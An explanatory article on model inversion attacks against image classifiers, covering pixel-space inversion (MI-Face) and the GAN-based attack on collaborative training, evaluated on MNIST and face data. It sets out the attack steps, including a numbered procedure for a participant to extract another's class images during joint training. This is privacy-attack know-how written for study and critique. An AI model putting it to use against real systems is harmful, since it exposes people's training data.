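# Model inversion attacks on image classifiers: simple inversion and GAN-based reconstruction on MNIST

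## What is a model inversion attack?

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model to recover information about its training data. A classifier normally takes an image and returns a label. The attacker instead starts with a label, such as a person's name in a face-recognition system, and searches for an image that fits it, hoping the result will resemble the photographs in the training data. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, define the attack as a search for a reverse mapping which, given the model and some prior knowledge, recovers training data or sensitive characteristics that the model represents. The prior is whatever the attacker assumes or has learned about how such data look, independently of the model under attack (the target classifier). It matters a great deal for digits, because an attacker who already knows what handwriting looks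 like can produce a convincing "3" with little help from the target classifier.

The term "model inversion" comes from a medical study, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014). It examined a linear regression model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from variants of two genes and facts such as age, height and weight. An attacker who has the model and knows a patient's actual dose and background can use them to guess the patient's genes. One of the genes, VKORC1, comes in only three combinations, so the attacker can run all three through the model, compare each predicted dose with the real one, weight the candidates by how common they are, and choose the best. This was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than guessing from population frequencies, and only about 5% worse than a regression trained specifically to predict the gene.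 It also worked slightly better (by about 4%) on patients in the training set than on others, so a small part of the leak was specific to those patients.

An attacker can try every candidate when there are three genotypes, but not when the target is an image, because a grey image of 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each has about 10^1888 versions. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart replaced enumeration with gradient descent on the pixels in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. This method, called pixel-space inversion or simple inversion, produced recognisable faces from a name and access to a face classifier.

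### MNIST and its classifiers

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes from 0 to 9. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the handwriting to US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of gravity at the centre of a 28 by 28 frame. Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, and those near the edge are mostly zeros. The training set has 60,000 images, roughly 6,000 per class, and the official test set has 10,000.

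Researchers have used MNIST as a benchmark for more than twenty years, and it is now an easy one. Yadav and Bottou trained a variant of LeNet-5, a 1990s network design, and it mislabelled about 0.8% of the test images.

Such a classifier turns the 784 numbers into ten scores, one per class, and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, its probability is

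$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the score for "3" is 5 higher than each of the other nine, the formula gives "3" a probability of about 0.94, and if it is 10 higher, the probability is 0.9996. A probability close to one therefore means that "3" scored far above the other nine digits, but it doesn't measure how much the image looks like a 3.

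Three types of classifier come up again and again in work on inversion, and they differ in how they compute the scores:

- **Softmax regression** is the simplest. Each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the whole model for MNIST has 7,850 adjustable numbers.
- **A multilayer perceptron** puts one or more hidden layers in between. Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of all the pixels and bends the result with a non-linear function, and the scores depend on those units.
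- **A convolutional network** slides small filters, say 5 by 5 pixels, across the image, so that it can detect the same stroke or corner wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these local findings into larger shapes.

### Gradients with respect to the input

Training and inversion use nearly the same machinery. To train a network, its owner shows it labelled images, measures the error with a loss $L$, and computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The weights $\theta$ then move a little way in the direction that reduces the loss, while the images stay as they are:

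$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

The small number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In pixel-space inversion the attacker freezes the weights and moves the image $x$ instead, uphill on the score of the chosen class:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient in this second formula has 784 entries, one per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the score for "3" changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, calculates both kinds by working layer by layer from the output back to the input.

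Before the idea was used as an attack, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to see what a network trained on 1.2 million photographs had learned about each class. They started from a blank image, kept the weights fixed, and adjusted the pixels to raise the class score while penalising large pixel values. They used the raw score $S_c$ instead of the probability $P_c$ because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and their attempts with $P_c$ gave less striking images. They described the result as an image "representative of the class in terms of the ConvNet class scoring model". A high score from that model doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise the class in the image.

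How well the gradient guides the search depends on the model. In softmax regression the score is $S_c = w_c^{T} x + b_c$, so the gradient is the weight vector $w_c$ for every image. Each step adds more of the same pattern, which acts as a kind of template for the class. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image and describes the score only near the current image, so different starting images can lead the search to quite different results.

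### Three goals

People use "inversion" and "reconstruction" to describe at least three different aims, and a result that achieves one may not achieve another.

The most modest aim of a model inversion attack is to recover a class representative, an image with the typical features of a class. The attacker needs only the target classifier and a label. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) notes that a representative is most useful when all the images under a label are alike, such as faces of one person, or when the attacker does not know what the label stands for. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) give the example of a class called "jj3h221f". An attacker who recovers a picture of a horse learns that the class contains animals, probably horses, even if no such horse was in the data. The "3"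 class in MNIST contains thousands of differently written digits, so a typical 3 may match none of them.

A different aim is to recover the input that produced a given output. The attacker has intercepted the ten probabilities that the classifier returned for an image, perhaps 0.93 for "3" and 0.05 for "8", and tries to reconstruct that image, which does not have to come from the training set. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu et al., 2024) describes the usual method, in which the attacker runs many of their own images through the classifier and trains a second network to map the outputs back to the images. Because the ten probabilities add up to one, they contain only nine independent numbers, which are not enough to determine 784 pixels. The second network fills in the rest based on the images it was trained on.

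The most demanding aim is training-image reconstruction, the recovery of one particular image from the training set. A label is not enough for this, since about 6,000 training images share the label "3". The attacker needs information about the individual image. This could come from the model's parameters, if training left any there, or from a blurred or partly hidden copy of the image.

The literature does not always distinguish between recovering a training image and producing a representative image of a class. Fang and colleagues write that model inversion lets an adversary "fully reconstruct" training samples. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of reconstruction attacks, likewise describes methods that raise the likelihood of a class as attempts to reconstruct the training dataset, although that objective does not refer to any single training image. Zhou and colleagues are more careful, writing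 that the attacks usually recover representative examples, attributes or a subset of the data. For digits, a reconstruction that looks like a 3 should be treated as a class representative unless it is shown to match a specific training image.

Model inversion is easy to confuse with two related attacks. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. In gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs inputs from the gradients that participants exchange when they train a model together. A model inversion attacker targets a finished model and does not see those gradients.

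### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters, so they can compute the input gradient exactly. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Some black-box services return a probability for every class and others return only the predicted label, which makes a large difference in practice.

If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel at a time and observing the output. This takes about two queries per pixel, or 1,568 queries for a single step on an MNIST image. Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on their face classifiers in 2015. The attack on softmax regression took about a minute and produced pictures that looked identical to those from exact gradients, but they estimated that each experiment on their multilayer perceptron would take 50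 to 80 days. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has even less information, because the label stays the same under most small changes to the image, and has to use other kinds of search.

An attacker may have public data as well as access to the model. Private data are the images the owner used to train the target classifier, and public data are other images of the same general kind that the attacker can get, such as faces from the internet. The most effective way to turn public data into a prior has been to train a generator on them.

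### Generative adversarial networks

A generator $G$ is a network that turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image $G(z)$. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator learns by competing with a second network, the discriminator $D$, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who introduced the method, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

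$$\min_{G} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is an average over real images and is highest when $D$ outputs values close to 1 for them. The second is an average over generated images and is highest when $D$ outputs values close to 0 for them. Training alternates between a discriminator step that increases the whole expression, using a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and a generator step that decreases the second term. The generator never receives a real image as input and improves only through gradients passed back through the discriminator.

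In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, because a good discriminator rejects early images so confidently that the second term goes almost flat. The new objective gives a stronger gradient at that stage. They also proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game reaches its optimum when the generator's images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 for every image. Real networks don't have this guarantee. They also warn that the generator may map too many latent vectors to the same image.

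The latent vector makes a GAN useful to an attacker. In the MNIST experiments of Hitaj and colleagues, it has 100 entries, drawn at random. No single entry has an assigned meaning, but after training, neighbouring vectors tend to give similar images. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one latent vector to another, the generated digit gradually changed into a different one. An attacker can therefore hold the generator fixed and adjust the latent vector $z$ until the target classifier gives the generated image $G(z)$ a high score for "3". In this method, called generative inversion, the attacker computes the same gradient as before and then carries it back from the pixels to the latent vector.

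In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) built an attack of this kind with a GAN trained on public data. The public and private images had no classes in common, so the generator could learn what handwriting looks like in general without training on any examples of the digits under attack. This separation matters because a generator trained on all ten digits can draw a good 3 before it has any contact with the target classifier.

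### Why digits, and what goes wrong

The shape of a digit isn't private, but researchers attack MNIST classifiers because the images are small, the networks train quickly, and anyone can see at a glance whether the output is a digit. The digits are an imperfect substitute for faces or medical scans. Each MNIST class contains digits from many writers, while a face classifier has one person per class, so a readable digit is much weaker evidence of a privacy breach than a recognisable face would be.

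Pixel-space inversion can fail even on a dataset as simple as MNIST. Hitaj and colleagues trained a convolutional network on all 60,000 training images and ran the attack with white-box access and exact gradients. It produced no clear digits, although the same method worked well on multilayer perceptrons. Convolutional networks are usually the better classifiers and label more than 99% of unseen MNIST digits correctly, but following the gradient back to the pixels did not reveal what the network had learned about the digits' shapes.

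## How does simple inversion work, and when does it succeed?

Pixel-space inversion was more successful before anyone tried it on a convolutional network. Fredrikson and colleagues designed it in 2015 for face recognition, and it worked best on the simplest classifier they tested. That success is due in good part to the input gradient, which for such a classifier is nearly a picture of the class.

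### The algorithm

For a chosen class $c$, their procedure, MI-Face, runs as follows:

1. Start from an image $x_0$ in which every pixel is zero.
2. Compute the cost of the current image, $J(x) = 1 - P_c(x) + A(x)$, where $P_c$ is the classifier's probability for the chosen class and $A$ is an optional auxiliary term.
3. Move the pixels a small way in the direction that lowers the cost, $x \leftarrow x - \lambda \nabla J(x)$.
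4. Clean up the image, for example with a filter that removes noise.
5. Stop if the cost no longer improves or has reached a threshold. Otherwise go back to step 2.
6. Return the image with the lowest cost.

The auxiliary term represents anything else the attacker knows. Fredrikson and colleagues set it to zero when reconstructing a face from a name alone. They used it in a companion attack, where the attacker tries to sharpen a blurred photograph enough to identify the person. The term could also penalize rough, speckled images.

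The clean-up step also did nothing in most of their experiments. They used it only for the most complex of their three networks, a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose hidden layers learn to compress an image into a short code and restore it. They searched over the codes of the first hidden layer, and at every step they decoded the current code into pixels, applied a denoising filter and a sharpening filter, and encoded the result again. For the other two networks they used no filters and reconstructed the faces from the gradient alone, although Zhou and colleagues describe the 2015 attack in general as optimising pixels with denoising and sharpening.

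Fredrikson and colleagues allowed at most 5,000 steps, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The search ends early if the newest image has a cost at least as high as the worst of the previous 100, so the cost can rise a little without ending the search. The paper also sets a threshold of 0.99 but describes it confusingly. The pseudocode stops the search once the cost falls to 0.99, which means a confidence of only 1%. A completely undecided classifier would already give each of the 40 people 2.5%. The accompanying text reverses the inequality, which doesn't resolve the problem. The sensible reading is that the search should stop at 99% confidence, but anyone who reimplements the attack has to decide this for themselves.

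### Results on faces

Fredrikson and colleagues ran their tests on 400 black-and-white photographs from the AT&T face database, ten for each of 40 people. They used seven photographs per person for training and three for validation. Each photograph has about 10,304 pixels, roughly thirteen times as many as an MNIST digit.

| Target classifier | Hidden layers | Error rate | Average steps | Average time | Reconstructed faces |
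|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | none | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 s | sharp, recognisable features |
| Multilayer perceptron | one, 3,000 units | 4.2% | 3,096 | 1,299 s | faint outline of the features |
| Denoising autoencoder | two, 1,000 and 300 units | 3.3% | 4,729 | 693 s | considerably blurrier |

The error rates correspond to nine, five and four mistakes on 120 validation photographs, so the classifiers had fairly similar accuracy, but the reconstructions differed far more.

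To test whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the matching person or answered that none of them matched. In 80% of the trials, the five included a photograph of the right person that the classifier had not trained on. For softmax regression, 75% of all answers were correct, and workers identified the person up to 87% of the time when that person's photograph was included. Random guessing would be correct just under 20% of the time. The other two networks did worse, but still at least twice as well as guessing.

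The paper also reports nearly 95% for "skilled" workers on softmax regression. This figure should be discounted somewhat because workers counted as skilled only if they completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% correct, so they were selected partly on the score being reported.

Three networks and one small dataset are too little evidence to conclude that deeper networks are harder to invert. The autoencoder attack searched a different space from the other two. It also averaged 4,729 steps against a limit of 5,000, so most runs must have ended at or near the limit, and some of the blur may come from unfinished searches. The difference between 5.6 steps and 3,096 is harder to attribute to such details, and the mathematics of softmax regression explains at least the short search.

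### Why softmax regression gives up its templates

In softmax regression the raw score of a class has a fixed gradient, the template $w_c$. MI-Face works with the probability, though, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. Its logarithm is

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k \exp S_k.$$

The first term contributes $w_c$ to the gradient. The second term contributes every $w_k$, each multiplied by $\exp S_k / \sum_j \exp S_j$, which is just $P_k$. The whole gradient is therefore

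$$\nabla \log P_c = w_c - \sum_k P_k\, w_k.$$

The gradient $\nabla \log P_c$ is the weight template of the chosen class minus the average of all the templates, weighted by each class's current probability. MI-Face increases $P_c$ rather than $\log P_c$, but $\nabla P_c = P_c \nabla \log P_c$, so the direction is the same and only the step length changes.

A tiny example shows what the subtraction does. Take an image of four pixels in a two-by-two square, listed as top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. Suppose a classifier has three classes, "left column bright", "top row bright" and "right column bright", with no constants and these weights:

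$$w_{\text{left}} = (3,0,3,0), \quad w_{\text{top}} = (3,3,0,0), \quad w_{\text{right}} = (0,3,0,3).$$

The attacker wants "left" and starts from a blank image. All scores are zero, so each class has probability 1/3 and the average template is $(2,2,1,1)$. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$(3,0,3,0) - (2,2,1,1) = (1,-2,2,-1).$$

Both left pixels get brighter and both right pixels get darker, as they should. But the bottom-left pixel brightens twice as much as the top-left one, although $w_{\text{left}}$ gives them equal weight. This is because the top-left pixel is also bright in the "top" class, so it is weaker evidence for "left".

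To take the step, multiply this gradient by $P_{\text{left}} = 1/3$ and by a step size, say 0.3. Repeating the calculation gives the following images:

| Step | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.17 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.19 | −0.49 | 0.49 | −0.19 | 0.93 |
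| 18 | 0.26 | −0.80 | 0.80 | −0.26 | 0.99 |

The left column is visible after a single step. (Real pixels can't be negative, so an attacker would set negative values to zero or rescale the image before looking at it.) The later steps mostly add contrast, but unevenly. By step 18 the bottom-left pixel is about three times as bright as the top-left one, up from twice. This happens because "right" now has almost no probability, which leaves "top" as the main alternative, so the gradient increasingly points along $w_{\text{left}} - w_{\text{top}} = (0,-3,3,0)$.

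With digits, the same thing should happen to a "3" whose closest competing class is "8". The search darkens the places where an 8 has ink and a 3 does not, and it exaggerates that difference the longer it runs. The classifier's probability for "3" can therefore rise without the image becoming a more typical 3.

None of this would produce a recognisable image if the templates themselves were meaningless. They aren't, because of the way the classifier learns them. When gradient descent processes a training image $x$, it changes the template of class $c$ by

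$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \eta\,(t_c - P_c)\,x,$$

where $t_c$ is 1 if the image belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. Training adds some multiple of each image to the template of its own class and subtracts multiples of it from the others. Apart from whatever values the weights had at the start, the finished template is literally a blend of training images, with positive amounts of its own class and negative amounts of the rest. In the face experiment the positive part came from seven photographs of one person. In MNIST it comes from about 6,000 different 3s, so one would expect a thick, smudged digit with dark patches around it.

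Two more properties help the attacker. First, the log-probability of softmax regression is a concave function of the pixels, so an uphill search can't get stuck on a poor image at a false peak. Second, the search can move in only a few directions. Every gradient is a combination of differences between templates, and MNIST's ten templates have only nine independent differences, so pixel-space inversion of softmax regression moves through at most nine of the 784 dimensions. If it starts from a blank image, it can produce only mixtures of those nine differences.

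The templates can still contain noise. Some pixels near the edge of the frame are zero in every MNIST training image, and the update above multiplies by the pixel's value, so the weights for those pixels never change. If those weights started as random numbers, they will appear as noise in the reconstruction.

### What a hidden layer changes

In a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer, hidden unit $j$ outputs $h_j = \sigma(u_j^{T}x + b_j)$, where $u_j$ holds the unit's pixel weights and $\sigma$ is a function such as the sigmoid. The score of class $c$ is $S_c = \sum_j v_{cj} h_j$ plus a constant, and its gradient is

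$$\nabla S_c = \sum_j v_{cj}\, \sigma'(u_j^{T}x + b_j)\, u_j.$$

The fixed template is now a mixture of the patterns $u_j$, in proportions that depend on the current image through the slope $\sigma'$. A sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 and about 0.007 at an input of 5. As the image changes, some units flatten out and contribute almost nothing to the mixture, while others contribute more. The search can therefore change direction, slow down or settle on a peak that depends on where it began. With 3,000 hidden units, the mixture can also vary in far more than nine directions, so there are many more ways to raise the score without producing a recognisable image.

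However, a shallow perceptron keeps part of the earlier advantage. Close to the starting image, the slopes hardly change, and the network behaves much like softmax regression with a single template per class. The patterns $u_j$ also come from the training data as before, because each hidden unit in the first layer receives the whole image, and each training step adds a multiple of that image to the unit's weights. So the gradient is again a blend of training images plus a remainder of the original random weights. How recognisable the result is depends on how coherent the blend is and how large the remainder is.

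Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence for this picture in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. They trained perceptrons with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to separate odd from even MNIST digits. Pixel-space inversion from many random starting images kept producing similar blurry images, probably class averages. Some of the first-layer weights looked like digits too. In their standard set-up, they initialized the first layer with very small random weights (standard deviation 0.0001). This probably made the patterns cleaner than usual, because there was so little initial noise to remain after training.

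Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the attack works on perceptrons. Zhang and colleagues wrote that earlier attempts on neural networks, even simple ones, had failed to produce convincing results. But Fredrikson and colleagues found that workers matched the faces reconstructed from a perceptron at least twice as often as chance, and Hitaj and colleagues reported good results on perceptrons trained on digits. These judgements are compatible if "convincing" means realistic, because a faint outline can be enough to choose between five faces, and telling ten digits apart takes even less. The attack works less well on convolutional networks, partly because a filter of 5 by 5 pixels can't hold the outline of a whole digit.

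### MIFace and its settings

Anyone can run the attack in a few lines of code using MIFace, a version included in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library for testing the security of machine-learning models. According to the documentation, the method applies to any classifier with continuous inputs that exposes its class gradients, not only to face classifiers. The user passes in a classifier, the labels to invert and, optionally, starting images. MIFace has no settings for an auxiliary term or a clean-up filter, so it is the basic form of the attack, which Fredrikson and colleagues used on softmax regression.

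The default step size of 0.1, window of 100 steps and threshold of 0.99 also match the original values, but the default maximum of 10,000 steps is double the original. The documentation describes the threshold only as a stopping criterion and doesn't specify whether it applies to the cost or the confidence. It also calls the output "the inferred training samples", which overstates the result because the attack produces class representatives.

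MIFace needs white-box access. Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, the documentation for a commercial security-testing tool, describes a version for attackers who can only query the model, and a variant that saves queries by estimating the gradient from random samples. Such attacks need fairly precise probabilities. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the outputs of their softmax model to the nearest 0.05, the black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. This is probably because an undecided classifier with 40 classes reports about 0.025 for each one, which rounds to zero even after a small change to a pixel, so the estimated gradient is zero everywhere. Rounding does not protect against an attacker who has the weights.

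The starting image can affect whether simple inversion succeeds. MIFace starts from an all-zero image unless the user supplies another. This matches MNIST's black background, but the attack can fail if the classifier gives the chosen class almost no probability there, because $\nabla P_c = P_c \nabla \log P_c$ makes the steps tiny. Suppose a network classifies a blank image as a "1" with near certainty and gives "3" a probability of one in a million. Each step towards "3" is then a millionth of what it would be on the log-probability, and even 10,000 steps with the default settings would barely change the pixels. Raising $\log P_c$ or the raw score instead avoids this problem.

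The search can also start from random noise, but on softmax regression most of that noise remains in the output. The search can change the image in only nine directions, so the noise in the other 775 stays exactly as it was. A noisy output therefore doesn't prove that the classifier learned nothing about the digit, since the noise may have come from the attacker's starting image.

Starting from an average image has the opposite drawback, because it supplies some of the appearance of handwriting before the first gradient step. Packt's *Example model inversion attack*, a textbook exercise on a convolutional network for small colour photographs, starts this way and describes the approach as similar to the toolbox's sample notebooks. The average of all MNIST digits is a soft blob in the middle of the frame, with roughly the right size and stroke thickness. An average of 3s would already show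 most of what an attack on that class is meant to recover. Subtracting the starting image from the final one shows what the search added.

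## What happened when simple inversion and a GAN were compared on MNIST in 2017?

The evidence that simple inversion fails on a convolutional digit classifier comes from a short experiment that Hitaj and colleagues published in October 2017. They ran the comparison to show the limits of the older method before turning to their main subject, a different attack in which one participant in a joint training project spies on another.

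### The two halves of the comparison

Pixel-space inversion of an already trained convolutional network produced no clear digits. The network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, each filter 5 by 5 pixels. A pooling step after each convolutional layer shrank the result, and a layer of 200 units came before the output scores.

For the other half of the comparison, Hitaj and colleagues used DCGAN, a GAN with a convolutional generator and discriminator. The generator turns the latent vector into a 4 by 4 grid and enlarges it in three steps to a 32 by 32 image. The discriminator has the same architecture as the classifier. They ran the GAN ten times, once per digit, and stopped each run when the discriminator's accuracy passed 97%. The GAN produced readable digits.

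They concluded that inversion "works well" for multilayer perceptrons but "clearly fails" with convolutional networks. They thought the convolutional network had still learned the relevant information about digits, but that the gradients can lead the search to images unlike the training data.

### Why the test was uneven

| | Simple inversion | DCGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | finished classifier | discriminator that is still learning |
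| Contact with real digits | only through the final weights | through the discriminator, in every round |
| Model learns to reject the attacker's images | no | yes |
| What the search changes | pixels | the generator's weights |
| Evidence | sample images | sample images |

Hitaj and colleagues call the difference in timing significant. The difference in the third row of the table probably matters at least as much. If a GAN's generator finds noise that scores highly as a "3", the discriminator's next round of training lowers that noise's score. Nobody corrected the finished classifier this way, so any noise that it accepted as a 3 stayed available to the search.

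Both attacks had "all the data", but in different senses. The inversion attack could use only the information that the weights retained from training on 60,000 digits. In the GAN attack, the discriminator kept receiving real digits while the generator learned from it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown in 2014 that a GAN could generate MNIST digits under those conditions. An attacker who could supply the real digits would also have no need to reconstruct them.

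A fairer test would attack the same model with both methods. One could run pixel-space inversion on the final discriminator from the GAN half of the comparison, or train a generator against the finished classifier with no further access to the digits, but Hitaj and colleagues report neither test.

The evidence is also limited to one figure, with no count of how many outputs a person or an evaluation classifier could recognise. Hitaj and colleagues don't report the starting image, step size or number of steps for the inversion attack, any of which could change the result.

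The claim about perceptrons has even less support, because the comparison doesn't include one. Hitaj and colleagues cite "similar results" from Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, but that inversion test doesn't compare the two kinds of network either. It used only one network, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "truck". The outputs were unrecognisable, and the best vaguely resembled the average picture of a class.

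Shokri and colleagues attributed this failure to variety within each class, not to convolution. They argued that inversion yields an average of a class's features, which is meaningless when the images in the class differ widely, and they expected similar results from other models. This explanation fits MNIST badly because, as the same paper points out, images of any one digit look very similar. If variety within the class were the whole problem, inverting a digit classifier should produce at least a blurry but readable digit. The two failures may well have different causes.

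The comparison shows that one version of simple inversion can produce unreadable images even when the attacker has the exact gradients of a convolutional network that has learned MNIST. But no GAN was used to attack that trained network, so the comparison can't show that a GAN extracts more from it.

### The attack on collaborative training

The GAN part of the comparison makes more sense as a trial run for the main attack, in which the attacker doesn't have the real digits and someone else trains the discriminator on them.

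In collaborative training, several participants build one classifier without pooling their data. A central server stores the current parameters, and the participants take turns downloading them, training on their own images and uploading the changes. Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov had proposed this scheme in 2015 to protect privacy, and they gave Hitaj and colleagues their code.

In the digit experiments the victim holds all the images of 0 to 4 and the attacker holds those of 5 to 9. The network has eleven outputs, ten for the digits and one for an extra label that the attacker declares. Suppose the attacker wants to see a 3. The attack then runs as follows:

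1. Both participants train normally for a while, until the shared model reaches a chosen accuracy.
2. The victim downloads parameters, trains on the digits 0 to 4, and uploads the changes.
3. The attacker downloads the updated parameters and makes a private copy of the model to use as a discriminator.
4. The attacker trains a generator, adjusting its weights so that the copy classifies the generated images as "3".
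5. The attacker gives a batch of these images the extra label, adds them to the real digits 5 to 9, trains the local model on the mixture, and uploads the changes.
6. The participants return to step 2 and continue until training ends.

The attacker appears to follow the protocol and doesn't need to break into the server or the victim's machine. Only the content of one class is unusual, and no other participant can see it.

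Step 5 turns the shared classifier into a proper GAN discriminator. Write $P_3$ for the probability of "3" and $P_f$ for the probability of the extra label. When the victim trains on a real 3, $x$, the update raises $\log P_3(x)$. When the attacker trains on a generated image $G(z)$, the update raises $\log P_f(G(z))$. If the other nine labels get almost no probability on such images, $P_f$ is close to $1 - P_3$, so the two participants together are raising

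$$\log P_3(x) + \log\bigl(1 - P_3(G(z))\bigr).$$

This is the discriminator's half of the GAN objective, with $P_3$ in place of $D$. Step 4 instead trains the generator to increase $P_3(G(z))$. The victim therefore unknowingly supplies the real images for a GAN.

The extra label also makes the victim's updates more informative. For a real 3, the derivative of the victim's loss with respect to the score for "3" is $P_3 - 1$. If the model is already 99% sure, the derivative is only −0.01 and the image changes the model very little. If the generated 3s are so good that the model gives the real one a probability of 0.55 for "3" and 0.44 for the extra label, the derivative is −0.45, which is 45 times as large, and most of the correction trains the model to tell real 3s from generated ones. The attacker downloads the updated model in the next round.

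### Results on digits

Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack with three levels of parameter sharing. In one run, both participants uploaded and downloaded every parameter. In another, they downloaded everything but uploaded only 10% of the parameters each round, and in the last they exchanged only 10% in both directions. The attack worked in all three runs. It also worked when noise was added for differential privacy, as long as the model could still learn. The figure shows each generated digit beside the victim's closest training image, measured by the total difference in pixel values. This helps readers judge the likeness but doesn't show that the generated digit is a copy.

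They also ran the attack without step 5, so the generator still learned from the changing model but its images were never used as training data. This comparison is better controlled than the one with simple inversion, because both versions have a generator and live access to the model and differ only in the feedback. For the digits 0 and 3, the images with feedback were much clearer, even after only 50 rounds of training per participant. Live access to a changing classifier therefore accounts for only part of the success, though the evidence is again a set of pictures without a score.

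During these experiments they noticed that the generator starts to give good results once the model reaches about 80% accuracy. They mention this in passing and don't plot image quality against accuracy, so the number is only a rough guide. But 80% is a poor score on MNIST. If the observation is right, the victim reveals what a digit looks like long before the classifier is good enough to use, so stopping the training a little early would not help.

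Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday (2019), in *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning*, repeated the attack with the same division of digits. They attacked each of the victim's five classes in turn, with full parameter sharing, and obtained images that closely resembled the target digits. They suggest that one reason it helps to train the generator alongside the classifier is that the classifier's gradients are still well-behaved early in training.

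Sariyildiz and colleagues proposed a defence in which each participant replaces the public class scores with a secret vector, or key, for each class, and the shared network learns to map images close to the right key. When they gave the attacker the exact key for a digit, the attack worked as before. When the attackers had to guess keys with about 16,000 entries, a separately trained MNIST classifier recognised none of the generated images. Access to the rest of the network is evidently not enough without the target class's score. They also found that the generator tended to settle on a single image, so a successful attack may show one way of writing a 3 instead of the victim's whole range.

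### Conditions outside the experiment

The way the digits are divided favors the attacker. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) object that the attack assumes one participant owns all the training data for the target class, and say they know of no real deployment where this is so. If several participants had images of 3s, the shared model's representation of a 3 would blend their handwriting. Melis, Song and colleagues also object that the attack recovers only class representatives.

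The GAN attack also requires the attacker's changes to reach the shared model at full strength. In the scheme that Hitaj and colleagues attacked, participants update the model one after another. In federated learning, which is now more familiar, the server usually averages everyone's updates, so with 20 equal participants the attacker's contribution shrinks to a twentieth. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, ran the GAN attack under these conditions on the AT&T faces, and it did not converge. They attribute this to averaging, which dilutes the effect of the extra label. The number of participants alone probably does not explain the failure, since Hitaj and colleagues recovered a face from a group of 41 who took turns.

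Wang and colleagues also ran simple inversion on the same faces and, unlike Hitaj and colleagues, measured the results numerically. They used the inception score, which has a minimum of 1 and rises when images are both distinct and varied according to a separate classifier. Real photographs scored 1.55, the GAN attack 1.18 and simple inversion 1.01. The two attacks rank in the same order as in the MNIST comparison, but the score is a weak measure of likeness, since images from one version of Wang and colleagues' own rival attack scored 1.61, higher than the real photographs.

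The two groups also disagree about the attack's side effects. Hitaj and colleagues found that feeding back the generated images made the shared model learn faster. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the attack lowered the shared model's accuracy and made it swing widely from round to round, which the other participants might notice. The datasets and update rules differed, so both observations could be correct.

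In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) evaluated nine attack methods, including this one, and concluded that none could effectively recover participants' data in a realistic federated setting, even without defences. The clean digits reconstructed in 2017 are therefore a poor guide to the risk in an ordinary federated system.

### Live access and finished models

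Model inversion in the strict sense begins after training ends, so the attacker cannot watch the classifier change or make the victim train it to tell real 3s from generated ones. The collaborative attack works only if the attacker takes part in training and the victim keeps training after the attacker starts interfering.

The GAN attack requires less access than some other attacks on joint training. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that any participant can run it, whereas attacks that reconstruct images from gradients require individual participants' updates, which normally only the server sees.

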